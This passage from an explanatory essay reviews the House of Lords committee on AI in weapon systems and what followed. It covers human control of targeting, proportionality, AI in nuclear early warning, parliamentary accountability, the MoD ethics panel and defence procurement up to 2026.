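Lincoln also told the committee that the ministry was writing a joint service publication, an internal rulebook that applies across defence. It would require developers to build the ethical principles into their systems and analyse the hazards of using AI, and the ministry would then verify the results. The government promised to publish it in early 2024. It appeared that November, under Labour, as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. JSP 936 is the main policy to come out of the promise to put the principles into practice, and it makes named senior officers responsible for doing so. The ministry had started work on it before the committee's report came out, so the committee cannot take all the credit. Because JSP 936 is internal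 policy, ministers can change it without asking Parliament.

### Can software judge proportionality?

Browne wanted a technical answer on whether an algorithm can make the proportionality decisions the law requires. Nolan said it could not, because the military advantage of an attack depends on the wider campaign, which a weapon cannot assess from images of its surroundings.

Yusef explained that a simple image classifier turns a picture into numbers and uses a mathematical boundary to sort them into classes. In her example, the software classified a cat as a dog even though its calculations were correct. She feared that after an attack on civilians, the weapon's record would show that "the maths says it was a target".

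Enemark thought the task impossible in principle because only humans can judge proportionality. Houghton answered that others believe a silicon chip can do anything a person can. Nolan's objection is easier for technology to overcome. She was speaking in 2023 about weapons that process images. Current AI models can also read orders and intelligence reports, though this does not prove that they have good judgement. A commander could also tell the weapon in advance how much the target matters, but this estimate could be out of date by the time the weapon attacks.

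The committee accepted that autonomous weapons could be faster and more accurate and might reduce casualties, and it asked the ministry to compare them with the fallible people and older systems they would replace. Deverell complained that critics compare new technology with perfection instead of with war as it is. He thought AI might eventually be better than people at telling soldiers from civilians.

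Lisvane cautioned that forces may press an unmanned attack harder than one that puts their own people at risk. Fear of losses is one reason commanders break off an attack. This is another reason, besides Lubell's, to doubt that more precise weapons will reduce total harm.

### Three hard cases

In the Lords debate, Earl Attlee described a drone that finds an enemy armoured battalion. The vehicles are parked close together in the open without camouflage, and their crews are sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. The officer controlling the drone has read an intelligence summary indicating that the enemy's forces are losing cohesion. He would realise that this unit had given up and would not attack it. A drone acting alone might classify the battalion only as an easy target. AI can now process intelligence summaries too, so the drone could have information that Attlee assumed it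 would lack. But the law protects soldiers who clearly show that they intend to surrender, and it takes judgement to decide whether these crews have done so.

Attlee's other example was a drone with a jammed radio link. He thought an army fighting for survival would have to let it choose its own targets. Lord Clement-Jones replied that Attlee had "in a sense argued against himself", since the first example showed why a person should decide.

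The two examples are hardest when combined, because jamming cuts off the officer who would have spared the battalion. The ministry could say there was enough human involvement if the officer had restricted the drone to a certain area, time and type of target. Those restrictions would protect civilians outside the area, but not a battalion that had surrendered inside it. If the committee's "control" means approving the actual target, the drone must turn back.

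The third case, from Gaza, shows that human approval can mean very little. Baroness Hodgson cited reports that Israeli forces used a system called Lavender to identify people as targets and considered each person for about 20 seconds. The Bishop of Newcastle mentioned a database of 37,000 potential targets and quoted an intelligence officer: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier". The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants.

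One officer who spent 20 seconds on each target and worked eight hours a day could approve all 37,000 in 26 days. Because a person approves every target, such a system is not a fully autonomous weapon. But 20 seconds is hardly enough to read the evidence, let alone question it. Van Benthem had told the committee that some states would not count such "nominal human input" as human intervention. A rule that a person must approve each attack is therefore of little use unless that person has enough time and information to refuse.

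### AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons

The committee was strictest about nuclear weapons. It asked the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which includes the sensors that detect an attack and the means of ordering a launch. The government replied that "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems" it would maintain "human political control" of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times. It was encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

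Suppose satellites detect several sources of heat and AI software identifies them as missile launches. Officials tell the prime minister, who has a few minutes to decide what to do. This arrangement would keep the government's promise, because an elected politician makes the decision, but it would break the committee's proposed ban, because AI produced the warning. Like the officer with 20 seconds for each target, the prime minister has the final say but little chance to check the AI's output.

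James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at Aberdeen, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that an American president would have about 30 minutes to respond to a Russian intercontinental missile, and as little as 15 minutes if the missile came from a submarine. He thought AI might help make sense of the information in that time. Christopher King of the UN's disarmament office stressed that human control is not enough, because leaders also need accurate information and as much time as possible to decide. He warned that attackers could use AI to trick an early-warning system into reporting a nuclear strike.

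Lisvane told the House that AI could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence from different sources and protect nuclear communications against cyberattacks. He said it could also set off arms races and leave less time for decisions. An enemy might hack the system or corrupt its training data, and officials might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact. He thought the possible consequences so terrible that Britain should at least lead efforts to achieve a ban, even though a complete ban would also rule out the benefits.

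Lord Lisvane had taken a narrower position in an interview with Army Technology in December 2023. He accepted that intelligence gathered with AI "may feed into political and military decisions", and said the risk of escalation lay in "consigning decisions" to AI. This is closer to the government's position than to the committee's recommendation, since it could allow AI in early warning as long as people make the decisions.

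Past false alarms do not show clearly whether AI would help. Lord Stevens mentioned Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. The Earl of Erroll recalled a similar scare, in which faulty sensors indicated an attack on the United States before someone became suspicious. He thought AI might have spotted the mistake more easily, or "might have done the opposite".

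A ban would also be hard to enforce. Johnson noted that inspectors can monitor nuclear material, which is physical, but that AI is mostly software and keeps changing. King shared the concern about verification but still saw value in a political commitment by all the nuclear states, especially if they also promised not to interfere with each other's command systems.

Britain, France and the United States had already jointly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes this broader than "human political control", because it covers the warning as well as the launch, though it does not prohibit AI from helping. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the American and Chinese presidents, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This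 was much the same commitment that Minto had asked other nuclear states to make seven months earlier, and it did not cover AI in early warning.

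## Parliament, public consent and procurement

Commanders answer to ministers for how they use a weapon, and ministers answer to Parliament. The committee thought ministers' accountability to Parliament was weak on AI. In the summary on the UK Parliament website, the members wrote that autonomous weapons needed "democratic endorsement". For this, the public would need to understand the weapons better and have confidence in how Britain used them, and Parliament would need a larger role in decisions about them. The committee did not ask for a parliamentary vote on each new weapon.

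### Why Lisvane wanted Parliament at the centre

Lisvane argued with James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, about consent at the end of the September 2023 hearing. Lord Clement-Jones had asked how the ministry knew what the public would accept. According to the transcript of the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, Cartlidge replied that elections settle such matters. He said that no manifesto can cover every development, so between elections a government acts in the national interest with the public's tacit support. He did not know what opinion polls showed.

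Lisvane was not sure he would let the minister "get away with" the idea that an election result authorises whatever policies follow. He said it was Parliament's job to scrutinise policies one by one, and added that a government seeking public approval for military AI needed people to understand it. An election is a particularly poor test of opinion on autonomous weapons, because voters choose between whole programmes and few base their vote on defence software.

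In the April 2024 debate, Lisvane said that Parliament must be "at the centre of decision-making" on these weapons. He said this would require it to have enough information and to anticipate problems rather than react to them. The committee had asked ministers for parliamentary time and for information that select committees could use. It accepted that some policy was highly sensitive, but said there were established ways of handling secrets and that ministers must not use secrecy to "sidestep accountability".

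The UK Government called parliamentary accountability "of paramount importance" and pointed to the closed briefings it had given the committee. Such briefings help members ask better questions, but they do not inform voters. The government also promised to share suitable information on classified programmes "via appropriate mechanisms", but it did not name those mechanisms or offer extra parliamentary time. Lisvane complained that ministers "seemingly make no effort to show how accountability would be achieved".

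Ministers were willing to promise little about the legal reviews of new weapons. The committee wanted them to show Parliament that the review system worked for weapons that keep learning after deployment. Lord Browne asked when the ministry would resume publishing the results of its Article 36 reviews, as he said it once had. Cartlidge answered that publication was subject to national security.

The Earl of Erroll doubted that Parliament could keep up. "We are no good at scrutinising at high speed", he told the House, and warned against slowing everything down with "overbearing scrutiny". This is a good argument against examining individual systems, which can change with every software update, but it is less persuasive against the committee's request for scrutiny of policy. The rules on when a weapon needs a new legal review, for example, change much more slowly than the software.

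### Consulting the public and counting the money

The committee also asked ministers to engage with the public on autonomous weapons. The government replied that it was "not widespread practice within Defence" to consult or poll the public at large. It relied instead on outside experts, campaign groups, events and other people's research. Its one example of research was an annual government survey of attitudes to data and AI in general. Someone who is happy for AI to read hospital scans may still object to AI choosing targets, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion on weapons.

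Lord Holmes of Richmond thought Britain already had a model in the Warnock inquiry of the 1980s, which engaged the public on IVF. He credited it with helping to turn something frightening into a normal part of life. Unlike IVF, AI weapons involve secrets that must be kept from an enemy, but ministers could, without revealing any, ask the public whether a person should approve every attack.

The committee wanted the ministry to publish its annual spending on AI. It said that without a figure, nobody could easily judge whether Britain was spending the right amount or compare its spending with that of other countries. The government agreed that such statistics were useful, but said that AI is usually one part of a larger system, so its cost is hard to separate. It compared the task to putting a value on the AI in a smartphone. Lord Stevens of Birmingham made the same objection in the debate,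 predicting that AI would become "ubiquitous, embedded and financially impossible to demarcate".

The Earl of Minto, the defence minister, nevertheless gave some figures later that afternoon, after Lord St John of Bletso said he could not find any. The ministry had spent more than £54 million on AI research in the last financial year and £115 million over three years. Outside pure research, Minto thought the investment was probably "nearer to about £400 million", though he did not say over what period. He also said about 250 projects were under way or about to start.

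These figures weaken the government's argument, since the ministry could evidently count its research spending and estimate the rest. An annual estimate would miss some of the AI in ships and aircraft, but it would show whether spending was rising if the method stayed the same. The government planned to make AI a separate category in its purchasing, partly to make spending more transparent. It is unclear whether the government has since published an annual total.

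### The ethics panel

The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel included experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. It first met in March 2021 and was meant to meet every quarter as a "permanent and ongoing source of scrutiny", according to *Military AI* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones. By September 2023 it had met six times, about half as often as planned. Drone Wars UK blamed the ministry's slow progress rather than the panel, whose members seemed keen to work.

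Ministers had said that transparency and challenge were central to their approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case". It asked the ministry to publish the panel's membership, terms of reference, agendas and minutes, along with an annual transparency report. It also wanted the panel to examine autonomous weapons and how the ethical principles work in armed conflict. The government accepted that it had "more to do", but said that the panel's remit already covered both subjects. In the April debate, Minto announced that the ministry had just published the minutes of all six panel meetings.

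Publication made the panel more open but did not give it more power. It was an advisory body with no authority to make decisions, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*. The panel's chairman, Paul Lincoln, was also the official responsible for carrying out the defence AI strategy.

The panel continued under Labour, which took office in July 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) cover its eleventh meeting, which the chief scientific adviser, Tim Dafforn, chaired on 3 December 2025. The panel had by then met five times in a little over two years, still well short of once a quarter. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on responsible AI across the ministry, is the closest thing to the transparency report the committee wanted, although it is not mainly about the panel's advice.

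The ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. The campaigners said the ministry apparently preferred experts to ethics. The new name need not mean weaker scrutiny, but it is unclear whether the group will publish its minutes. Ministers promised to keep independent advice "where it is required" in the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* (2026), a wider statement about its outside bodies, but this wording lets them decide when they need that advice.

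### Buying software from a ministry built for hardware

Lisvane began the September 2023 hearing with procurement. He quoted the Commons Defence Committee, which had called the ministry's system "highly bureaucratic, overly stratified, far too ponderous", and asked how the ministry could possibly buy AI well. He said a tank or a fast jet might take decades, but with AI the ministry might have only months.

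Under the traditional "waterfall" method, the ministry specifies everything at the start and waits for the finished product. Software bought this way can be out of date when it arrives. Cartlidge wanted to accept equipment that met about 70% of the requirement and improve it in service, an approach he called "spiral development". Lincoln gave a target of three years for software and five for conventional equipment. He said a new process, Commercial X, had cut the average time to reach a contract from about 240 days to 120.

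This was real progress, but the work only begins when a contract is signed, and AI changes a lot in three years. ChatGPT had been released nine months before Lincoln spoke.

Lord Hamilton feared that the new approach's constant dialogue with small suppliers would add to costs and delays. When he was a defence minister in the 1980s, reforms were supposed to make the ministry fix a requirement and keep to it, but the armed forces kept interfering. Spiral development does make it easier to keep adding things, so the ministry needs staff who can judge which additions are worth the expense.

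Such people are hard to hire. Baroness Doocey, a member of the committee, pressed Lincoln until he said that the ministry might pay AI staff about 50% of private salaries, "or less". A new pay framework added roughly 10%. Even if his estimate did not already include that increase, someone who could earn £100,000 elsewhere would get £55,000 instead of £50,000. Lincoln had no figures on how many key staff had left. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, giving evidence with him, said that many specialists would probably leave after five to seven years, but that their skills would still benefit the country.

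The committee said that this situation "cannot be allowed to continue" and suggested creating new pay scales or borrowing staff from companies. The government replied that it might not be able to compete on pay, but would look at allowances, exchanges with industry and a new head of AI skills. Borrowing staff would bring in expertise quickly, but the ministry would have to keep them away from bids by their employers and their employers' rivals.

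In the April debate Lisvane said that preparing defence procurement for AI might require "revolutionary change". The committee's report proposed an independent body of experienced executives to overhaul how the ministry buys AI. This body would recommend how to set clear objectives for a system in advance and how to check after deployment that the system meets them, with regular independent audits. The government said it would "examine options" for outside expertise, "potentially including an independent body", but did not commit to the audits. Lisvane told the House that ministers had accepted a recommendation to "explore" such a body, which overstated their agreement, because the report had asked them to set one up.

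Contract terms also matter, because a supplier may otherwise refuse to let the ministry inspect its model or training data. The government said it would consider requiring suppliers to disclose both. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) has since examined how procurement can affect the responsible use of military AI, including in Britain.

### Two cheers, or fewer

Lisvane gave the government's response "two cheers so far". He welcomed the government's promises on human control, the licensing of operators, the ethical principles, the ethics panel, data and careers in defence AI. He regretted that it refused to define autonomous weapons or support a new international instrument, was vague about Parliament, failed to rule AI out of nuclear command, and did not give enough detail on technical standards. Several of the promises were only to review or explore something,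 so his praise depended partly on what ministers did next.

Lord Mitchell was harsher and called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". He thought Whitehall was used to buying hardware from established arms companies and poorly equipped to deal with Silicon Valley. The field was also changing faster than the committee could describe it. Nvidia, by then the third most valuable company on the American stock market, had only one footnote in the report, and the committee had not come across the drone maker Anduril.

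This was why Mitchell had pushed for a standing review. He asked Minto to suggest a structure for one, but Minto did not. The government had to answer the committee's 36 numbered conclusions and recommendations, and the request that Mitchell accused it of ignoring was not among them.

Other peers worried more about too much caution than about neglect. Lord Houghton, a member of the committee, asked for reassurance that "undue caution" would not hold Britain back. He had told ministers in 2023 that opponents would not care about the rules, and that the greatest benefits of AI might come from using it where the risks were greatest. Stevens wanted Parliament to tolerate more risk and to spare officials "post-hoc 'Gotcha' censure" when they tried new ways of buying. He told the navy to "proceed with speed".

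The government said that the committee's message, "proceed with caution", mirrored its own approach. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) described the report as "hardly radical", because the committee's members came from the political and security establishment, but found several of its recommendations useful. The rejected proposals are harder to dismiss as the work of campaigners because a former Defence Secretary and a former head of the armed forces had backed them.

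### Defence policy under Labour

In the 2024 debate Baroness Anderson promised that a Labour government would appoint a national armaments director to take charge of procurement, and it did. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 also set the ministry faster targets for signing contracts: two years for major equipment, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. At least a tenth of the equipment budget was to go on novel technology. These targets address the committee's complaint about speed, but not its request for independent oversight.

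The review also promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web". Sir Richard Barrons, a retired general who helped write it, explained the idea to the Commons Defence Committee in July 2026. The web will collect information from satellites, drones, ships and phones, and AI will help rank targets and match them with weapons, "supervised by clever people". A new team called Taskforce RAID has £100 million to speed up AI adoption. According to Drone Wars UK, ministers have exempted it from some standard financial and procedural controls.

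Drone Wars UK argues against such haste mainly by pointing to the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had done weeks or months of target checking in days, and that some had expected the AI-enabled targeting system to flag out-of-date information. Faster procurement does not have to lead to hurried targeting, but Britain is building a similar system while relaxing some controls on AI projects.

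A sub-committee of the Commons Defence Committee reported in January 2025 that the ministry's practice on AI still fell short of its rhetoric, much as the Lords had found. That September, Clement-Jones co-chaired a meeting of the all-party parliamentary group on AI at which two British officers gave evidence, according to Big Innovation Centre's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026). All-party groups are informal, and the government does not have to respond to them as it does to select committees.

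Outsiders still struggle to find out what the ministry is doing with AI. Drone Wars UK has published a list of 26 military AI programmes, but the ministry refused to give details of three of them, all run by the Royal Air Force. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argued that secrecy and reliance on private contractors raised doubts about human control. The ministry itself has no central record of where staff use AI to write policy, and it leaves them to check the results themselves, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026).

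According to Drone Wars UK, the Financial Times reported in summer 2026 that the military was considering allowing lethal strikes without human approval. It is unclear whether ministers have put the idea to Parliament.
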